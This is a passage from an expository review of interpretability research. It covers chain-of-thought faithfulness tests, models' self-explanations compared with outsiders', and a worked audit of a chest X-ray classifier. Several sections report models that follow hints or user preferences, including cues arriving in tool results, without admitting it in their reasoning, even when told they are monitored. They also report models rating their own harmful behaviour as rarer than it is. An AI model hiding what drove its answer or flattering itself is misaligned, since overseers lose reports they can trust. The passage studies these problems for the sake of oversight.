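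Still, chance can hardly explain all the missing acknowledgements, and some of the pattern fits the idea that rationales follow what people usually write. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a hint leads to a correct answer, it is easy to write a textbook argument for that answer without the hint.

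The final answer shown to the user can be less informative than the reasoning. Using a simple word search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. But final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, so to judge this claim we would need to know how often they repeat other, equally important steps.

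Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every omission unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a network, so a rationale may be incomplete but correct in what it includes. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. I think whether an omission matters depends on what the reader is trying to find out. A doctor can use an incomplete rationale to check an argument for a diagnosis, but an auditor who asks whether the model deferred to a professor can't use one that leaves the professor out.

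### Cues in tool results and a model's own preferences

Newer models often work as agents that read emails, files and web pages, so a biasing cue can come from outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested cues from both sources on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In a typical task, the model advised on a county's vote about resettling refugees and was given evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as the user's browser history. It appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with identical wording in both places.

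The researchers multiplied two quantities. The first, CFR, is the share of answers that follow the user's preference. The second is the share of those answers whose reasoning doesn't record a decision to tailor the answer, which is 1 − VCR:

unverbalized adoption = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those admit the tailoring, then a fifth of all answers (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follow the preference without admitting it. Every model admitted the tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and also less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. The difference in admission rates between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

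Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the same model, asked without the cue, had not committed to a position. This helps, but with only two sides, an answer can still match the user's preference by chance. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, so chance matches may be common. If tool results influenced the models less than user messages did, a larger share of their matches would be due to chance, and part of the gap would not reflect unfaithfulness.

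The bias can also come from the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the Donation Bet task, in which the model estimates a number and one side of a threshold is the "good" side. The model frequently reached an estimate on the bad side and then revised its assumptions until the result fell on the good side. Each revision may look reasonable on its own, so to see the bias, a researcher has to swap which side is good and check whether the revisions now go the other way.

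### Explanations of behaviour on everyday prompts

Hint tests examine one factor that the researchers chose. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that some models contradict themselves even without a hint, answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and giving reasons for each answer. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the causes of unexpected behaviour in real conversations. The *Phineas and Ferb* example comes from that work.

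The study ran several models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out surprising behaviour and tested about 10 to 15 edits to find its cause. Another run of the model then judged whether the experiments supported the explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically saying 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed to `a` and `b`, it got the range wrong once in 30. With `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was about 57%. Removing the rest of the program, which should not matter if the names cause the error, made almost no difference. Together these edits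 are good evidence that Gemma relied on what the names suggest, because it made the error far more often when the names implied a maximum and a minimum.

The researchers turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 points". True claims came from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that changed it by at most 15. A language model then judged each claim, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that describe activations. Each score is the chance that the model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

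| Evidence about Gemma 3 27B | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| And an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| And a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| And sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, although similar tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited factor and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

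Sometimes a description gave a true but irrelevant fact. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder described famous streamers. xQc is one, so the description explained why someone might think of him. As a result, the predictor's estimate that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

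The study has two important limits. The tools could only read activations, because intervening on them would have been close to making the edit itself. The study also favoured behaviour with a clean cause in the prompt, which anyone with access to the model can test by making the edit. The tools might do better on questions that no edit can settle, but this result gives no reason to expect that.

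### Training models to give better explanations

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a training method. A second model, the simulator, reads a rationale and predicts how the first model would answer a changed question. Training rewards rationales that lead to correct predictions, so it discourages both hiding a hint's influence and claiming an influence that wasn't there. The score combines the two:

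G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences recognised).

For the invented table above, this is √(0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52 if the simulator believes every rationale. A model that always credited the professor would get √(1 × 0) = 0. The training raised monitoring scores by about 35 points on planted cues, but prediction accuracy by only about 2 points on more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most. It also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The models seem mainly to have learned to report a certain kind of cue.

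Karvonen and colleagues trained models on their more varied claims instead. After giving a response, the model had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed it. Before this training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time the edit removed the user's opinion. After training on about 37,000 claims from other prompts, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On exam questions with hints, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often answered yes when the hint hadn't mattered. On new everyday prompts, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 working from the transcript alone, so it is unclear whether they used any knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

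Training models to write out the causes in their own words worked less well. These explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A model can learn the form of a good causal explanation, including the experiments that supposedly support it, without getting the cause right.

### Training on mismatched reasoning

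In 2025, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the content of reasoning text matters by altering it during training. They trained some transformers to solve mazes after writing out the correct steps of a search algorithm, and trained others on mazes paired with the steps for unrelated mazes. The second group solved new mazes about as well as the first, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar types. The meaning of the steps can't have been what helped, even though they looked like an account of how the model found the path.

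Like other retraining tests, this experiment examines newly trained models, so a model trained on correct steps may still use them. The experiment is a strong reason not to infer faithfulness from good answers and sensible-looking steps, but only weak evidence against a rationale that has passed a direct test.

Also in 2025, Zhao, Tan and colleagues argued that reasoning text reproduces patterns from the training distribution. They trained small models from scratch on transformations of letter strings, and the models' reasoning failed when the task, its length or its format differed from the training examples. One reply is that results from small models trained on a single artificial task are weak evidence about large models trained on much more varied text. Another is that a model may still use a pattern it learned from training data to reach its answer, just as people who learn long division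 from examples use the written steps to get theirs.

### When the answer needs the text

Lanham and colleagues found some evidence that the content of reasoning matters. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots up to the same length, which gave the model as much room for hidden calculation but no information, and accuracy was no better than when the model answered directly. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy either, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing. The test with dots is not conclusive, because the model hadn't been trained to use them. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that specially trained models can use meaningless tokens to solve problems that they can't solve directly.

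Task difficulty seems to have the most effect on whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The larger the model and the easier the sum, the more often it gave the same answer with and without reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning, followed their effects, and likewise found that the role of the text depends on difficulty. A model may therefore answer an easy question without using its rationale, yet need the intermediate results in its rationale to answer a hard one.

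*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything about it, because using the hint takes no work. The findings suggest a better test, in which the hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation. The model will probably have to do that calculation in the text, where a monitor can see it. Complicated plans to deceive a user may also have to be written out, but a simple preference for one side of an argument needs no written steps.

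The paper also cites work by Levy and colleagues that treats a chain of thought as external working memory instead of a message to the reader. On this view, the model can use only some parts of the chain to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so an auditor needs to test individual steps.

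In one sample from Lanham and colleagues, the model had to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It wrote down the sums of four pairs, 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then gave the total of 492. To test whether the model used these sums, an auditor could change 181 to 191 and let the model continue. If the total becomes 502, the model used the changed number from the text. If the total stays at 492, the model may have corrected the error or never needed the line, so the auditor should check whether it can do the whole sum without writing anything.

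## Comparing a model's account of itself with an outsider's

When Qwen3-8B wrote that *Phineas and Ferb* was a big hit, it gave a reason that any television viewer could have given. As a control, researchers can ask an outsider, who sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal state, to explain the same behaviour, and then compare the accuracy of the two explanations. If the outsider does just as well, the model's account need not rest on its own decision process, though it may still be correct. If the model does better, it may have used privileged information, meaning information available from its internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

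### Observers who never saw the file

Comparing a self-report with an outsider's account is a control that comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own judgments by working out what would plausibly cause such judgments, not by observing how they made them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't seen any file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions of the details.

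The readers' and observers' average answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. For the intelligence rating, both groups' answers closely matched the details' actual effects, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations with the actual effects were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

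The experiment could easily have missed some self-knowledge. Each correlation compares group averages across only five details. Each woman read a single file, so nobody could measure what had influenced her individually, and averaging the reports removed anything specific to hers.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured introspection in individuals. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For a typical participant, the reported and estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.8 for homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of one participant's choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than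 the participant did. So people seem to have some privileged access to how they make choices of this kind.

### How much an explanation helps someone predict the model

To use the control on language models, researchers need a score for explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps another language model, the predictor, to guess the first model's answers to new questions. For example, the first model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The predictor sees the patient and the decision, and guesses what the model will decide about a second patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The improvement is the simulatability gain:

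gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

Because there is less room for improvement when the predictor is already accurate, Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

Suppose the predictor guesses 70 of 100 decisions correctly without explanations and 80 with the model's own. The gain is 10 points, and the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. If it guesses 79 correctly with an outsider's explanations of the same decisions, the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. Most of the help therefore came from things that any competent model could have written, such as that heart disease becomes more common with age. This is an explanation of the data, and it helps because the model's decisions follow the same regularity. Only the one extra correct guess, worth 3 points of normalised gain, suggests that the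 model's own explanations contained something the outsider's did not.

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The models' own explanations had a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Even perfect explanations couldn't have reached 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 78% and the gain was 36%. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

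They then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 points of normalised gain for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5, even when the other models were stronger. Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from having seen their own reasoning. The advantage is small, since 3 points of normalised gain in this study corresponded to roughly one more correct guess in 100, as in the example above.

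Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the outsider saw none of the model's other answers and only explained its own answer to the same question. If a model gives unusual weight to cholesterol, it may mention cholesterol more often in its explanations than an outsider would. But an outsider who had read a hundred of the model's earlier decisions might also have noticed that weight.

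### Training the model and the outsider on the same facts

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024; not the Binder who tested saliency maps) gave the outsider much more information. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the self-trained model, on 30,000 questions about what it would do in a given situation, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, the cross-trained model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the difference wasn't due to one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

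In another test, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Later papers summarise this study in different but accurate ways, because they refer to different experiments. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites it as showing that a model predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider does. Karvonen and colleagues, who found no privileged access when they compared self-trained and cross-trained models, cite it as finding no privileged access for hints. That result comes from a separate test, in which Binder and colleagues had models predict whether hints or follow-up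 questions, such as "Are you sure?", would sway their answers. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the self-trained models succeed by simulating themselves. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the tone of a film review they would write. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't explain why the model continues with "Fuji". An auditor could get the same information by running the model and reading its output.

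### Questions about features and interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about the inside of the network. They trained explainers to answer three kinds of questions about a target model:

- Which inputs activate a given feature?
- How does the output change if researchers replace an activation with one from a different input? (This is called activation patching.)
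- How does the answer to an exam question change if researchers remove a hint from the prompt?

The correct answers came from running these analyses on the target model. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, predicted the exact result of patching in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples. On hints, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hints when predicting its own behaviour.

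The feature descriptions show how much the comparison depends on the choice of outsider. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and each explainer received a feature's direction and described it in words, much as a verbalizer does. The first score is a language model's rating of how well the description matches a reference. The second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predict where in a text similar activations occur. Both scores are out of 100.

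| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a better translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target's close relatives did about as well as the target on features, so the advantage isn't unique to the target. Li and colleagues think it depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. An unrelated explainer needs an extra layer to translate the target's activations into its own format. When they trained this layer beforehand, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, so part of the outsiders' disadvantage was trouble reading the activations.

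Translation can't explain the results on hints, because both explainers received only text in that task. Self-simulation might explain them, because an explainer that started as a copy of Qwen can process the question without the hint and reach much the same answer as Qwen would.

### Answers that fit any AI assistant

The strongest evidence against a self-advantage comes from questions about general behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks covering sycophancy, discrimination, cheating and other behaviour. For sycophancy, the study measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected, then had the model predict these rates. The table shows the average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect.

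| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |
| The model's rates in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |

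More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself never gave the best result. Comparison with the 0.35 in the last row puts the model's own answer at a slight disadvantage, because an average of many answers contains less random error than a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar made a better comparison by checking one model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

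This wasn't because the models all behaved alike. In tests of whether AI agents follow a policy, nearly all of the reliable variation between situations was specific to the model, so there was plenty of model-specific behaviour for a model to predict. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that predictions became more flattering. Given a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, didn't predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller ones did.

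### Similar models predict each other

A model can also predict itself well without privileged information, just because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They measured each model's preference between two sentences both by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them and by asking it which was better English.

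If models can introspect, model A's answers should match A's probabilities better than a nearly identical model B's answers do. The sentence test showed no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and after accounting for similarity, there was no added benefit when A and B were the same model. Some of the pairs differed only in their random seed. Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity, so a close relative of Llama might have predicted it much better than GPT-4o did. The feature descriptions above are consistent with this objection. However, the models in the sentence test weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't rule out that such training could produce a self-advantage.

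Similarity between models can also hide a model's advantage in predicting itself. If two models succeed or fail together on 80% of questions, one can be right about the other 80% of the time just by predicting its own success. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, probes on another model's activations did about as well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts, but no better for mathematics. This fits the idea that a model's activations reflect whether it has recalled a particular fact. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because choosing only these questions handicaps the outsider. Anything in its activations that signals its own success now points to the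 wrong prediction about the other model.

### Why the studies disagree

Training in self-prediction accounts for some of the disagreement. Before such training, the models of Binder and colleagues predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer, and most of the null results come from models without it. But Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that untrained models predicted their own responses somewhat better than other models did, though those other models received no examples of the target's behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved only on questions like those in the training. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so what they learned to describe was partly how they had behaved before it.

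The type of question probably matters more. Models have the clearest advantage over outsiders in predicting a single short response or the effect of one intervention, which a model can work out by processing the input in question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents a rate, such as how often a model gives in to users across a whole exam subject, so the model can't look it up and has to rely on what it has learned about AI assistants in general. This doesn't explain why models had no advantage in predicting how they respond to "Are you sure?", which involves only one short exchange. Perhaps models give in to users in such similar ways that an outsider can learn the pattern from examples.

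### What a fair outsider needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's explanations of its heart disease decisions contain anything an outsider couldn't supply. The outsider should see the same patient descriptions and decisions, along with a good sample of the model's earlier decisions. If the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the outsider should see that reasoning too. If the hospital trained the model to explain itself, it should train the outsider on the same number of examples. And if the explanation comes from activations, the outsider needs a well-trained method for reading them.

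The outsider should also be about as capable as the model, and ideally the researchers should repeat the test with the roles reversed. They should ask both models about "this model" instead of "you", to avoid flattery. They should report separate results for patients on whom the two models disagree, because on the others the outsider can succeed by predicting the answer it would have given.

Comparison with a much simpler outside model is sometimes enough to cast doubt on a claim of self-knowledge. In earlier work, researchers asked Llama 3 70B to predict, from examples, how strongly its own knowledge would compete with a false statement in the prompt. It picked the correct level out of three 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier only on the word vectors of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time.

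*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Its experiments tested whether models could identify temperature, the setting that controls how random their text is. Models were no better at identifying their own temperature than that of other models. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models' answers followed the style of the text, which any reader can see.

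The most informative outsider would be a second model with the same architecture, trained on the same data with a different random seed. Anything it explains about the original model as well as the original does could come from the data or the architecture. Only an advantage for the original would suggest that its account of itself depends on its own particular network. Few developers train a large model twice, however, so the closest available outsider will usually be an earlier version from the same family, like Llama 3 8B in the test on features.

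## Running a complete check on one explanation

Suppose a hospital has a network that labels chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia and gets 91% of them right. Technicians on the wards put a small metal marker in the corner of each picture, while those in the emergency department don't. On many ward X-rays, a saliency map is brightest on the marker, and an auditor wants to know whether the network relies on the marker.

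The worry is realistic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was almost always right, partly because technicians had put a metal token in the corner of the image. Another network separated one hospital's ward X-rays from its emergency ones with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing where an X-ray was taken helped predict the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a similar example, a network for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on images showing a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 0.770 on images without one.

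### Writing down the claim

The auditor starts with the easiest step, writing a claim that could be false of this network even if the X-rays stayed the same. "Ward markers go with pneumonia" fails this test because it is only about the X-rays. "The network detects the marker" is about the network but is too weak, since a network can detect something without using it for the diagnosis.

A better claim is that erasing the marker changes the network's answer at least 10 percentage points more often than erasing a patch of equal size elsewhere. This claim could be false of another network trained on the same X-rays, because that network might ignore the marker. The auditor sets the 10-point threshold before running any test, so that the results can't influence it.

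### Randomizing the weights

Next, the auditor gives the network random weights and recomputes the maps for the same pictures. The new maps have a similarity of 0.15 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned, and the marker's sharp edges against a dark background aren't the only reason it appears bright in them.

Passing this test only justifies going on to the next one, because maps can pass and still be of little use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays. When they randomized only the final classification layer, the new Grad-CAM maps had correlations of 0.030 and −0.125 with the originals, so both networks clearly passed. They then tested whether positive findings were more likely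 to be correct when the maps concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure scored 0.484 for the convolutional network, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.646 for the network's own confidence.

### Erasing the marker

The auditor then picks 200 ward X-rays that the network labels as pneumonia and makes two copies of each. In the first copy, an inpainting program replaces the marker with matching background. In the second, the same program replaces a patch of the same shape in another corner. The network changes its answer for 70 of the first copies (35%) and 6 of the second (3%). The difference is 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the claim holds.

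The second copies are needed because editing can itself change a network's answers. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) reports that after 200 X-rays were inpainted, a network overestimated the patients' bone age by 28 months on average. The number of female patients that a network labelled as male rose from 12 to 85.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used the same kind of control. They erased lesions from medical images, made equal edits elsewhere, and measured the difference between how often each kind of edit changed a model's answer. A model that reacts only to signs of editing scores zero on this measure, as does a model that always gives the same answer. Nine commercial models still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the erased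 images. Some lesions may have been incompletely erased, since specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they checked, but even on those 20, the models reported the lesion 43% of the time. Because erasures can fail, the auditor should look through the edited X-rays before counting the changed answers.

The choice of filling matters too. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head that focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they covered the text with a plain grey patch, the patch attracted the head's attention, so they switched to inpainting.

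Their study also shows why erasing the marker is better than switching off the part of the network that responds to it. The head focused on corner text even in a network that had learned only from ordinary photographs and had never made a diagnosis. Switching the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed 4.9% of the answers on pictures where the head had focused on the text and 5.2% on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the diagnoses hardly depended on the text. Erasing the text from the pictures would help to decide between these explanations, because it removes the information from every part of the network at once.

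The 70 changed answers show that the network relies on the marker, but not that the map is right about individual X-rays. The auditor can test the map by checking whether answers change more often on X-rays where the map is brighter on the marker. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a statistic of this kind for saliency methods, the correlation between their scores and the actual effects of interventions. If there is no correlation, the map helped the auditor find a real problem but can't show which patients the problem affects.

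### Retraining without markers

The last step takes the most computation. The auditor removes the markers from all the training and test pictures and trains a new network. The inpainting program fills in the same corner of every picture, including those without a marker, because otherwise traces of the filling would reveal which X-rays came from the wards. The new network gets 90% right, compared with 91% for the old one, a difference that could easily come from the random seed.

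This network relies on the marker, though the data do not require it. If the auditor had only retrained, the marker would have looked unimportant, and the hospital might have kept the old network.

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real networks that identified the direction from which an X-ray was taken. A network trained on the original pictures became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test pictures. Networks trained on pictures without text did well whether or not the test pictures contained it.

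The 90% doesn't show that the new network bases its answers on the lungs. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so removing the metal token would have left many other clues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks for COVID-19 still used clues to a picture's source after researchers cropped the pictures to the lungs. The hospital should test the new network on X-rays from elsewhere before switching to it.

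### If the results had been different

The table shows how other results would change the verdict in the invented case. The second column gives the share of answers that change when the auditor erases the marker, then the share for the equal patch.

| Map similarity with random weights | Answers changed | Accuracy after retraining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 35%, 3% | 90% | The network relies on the marker, but the data don't require it |
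| 0.95 | 35%, 3% | 90% | The same, but the map is no evidence for it |
| 0.15 | 4%, 3% | 90% | No sign that the network relies on the marker, although the map depends on the network |
| 0.95 | 4%, 3% | 90% | The map describes the picture |
| 0.15 | 35%, 34% | 90% | Undecided, because the network reacts to editing |
| 0.15 | 35%, 3% | 75% | The network relies on the marker, and the rest of the picture can't replace it |
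| 0.15 | 4%, 3% | 75% | The results conflict, so the auditor should look for a mistake |

If erasing the marker changes few answers, the network may still use the marker but rely on another cue when it is missing. For example, ward X-rays might also carry the word "portable", and the auditor would need to erase both to see an effect.

A backup could also explain the conflicting results in the last row if retraining removed it along with the marker. Otherwise, a network that doesn't need the marker shouldn't lose 16 points without it, so the training run may have gone badly or the filling may have covered part of the lungs.

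### Testing 20 explanations at once

Suppose the auditor tests 20 explanations of the network, one for each region that the maps highlight. If all 20 are false and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.05 for each gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the overall level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

The p-value threshold of 0.0025 determines how many null networks the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor measures how much of each map falls on the marker for the real network and for B networks with random weights. If every random network scores lower than the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. Reaching 0.0025 therefore takes at least 399 null networks. With 399, if even one random network scores as high as the real one, the p-value rises to 2/400 = 0.005 and the explanation fails. With 799,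 the explanation can still pass with one such match, because 2/800 = 0.0025.

Some researchers leave out the added 1s and divide the number of matches by B, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that no correction for multiple tests can fix this, since zero is below any threshold. In their example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero by chance. If the auditor left out the 1s when testing 20 false explanations with 20 null networks each, the chance of at least one zero would be about 62%.

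Using 399 null networks takes less work than it may seem, because they need no training and the auditor can reuse them for all 20 explanations. For 200 X-rays, the auditor would need to compute 79,800 maps. The erasure test needs no null networks. A standard sign test on the 70 and 6 changed answers gives a p-value below one in a trillion.

### When retraining costs too much

An auditor usually can't retrain a large language model but can still use the erasure test to check whether the model relies on a cue. If it does, the auditor can report that and leave open whether the data require the cue.

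A smaller network may settle the question about the data. If a small network trained on pictures without markers reaches 90%, the rest of each picture contains enough information for that accuracy, and a larger network could presumably use it too. If the small network does worse, the result is inconclusive, because the network may just be too weak.

Fine-tuning the existing network is a poor substitute for retraining. Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all the layers of their network on chest X-rays, and the head still focused on corner text in 121 of the 123 pictures where it had done so before. Fine-tuning on pictures without text might work better, since text in their training data was still a clue to the diagnosis. But if the network never sees text during fine-tuning, little in the training would remove its response to text.

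Null models remain practical for a large model. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds take no more compute than running the model once, and researchers can estimate a result's uncertainty by resampling saved activations.

### A reporting checklist

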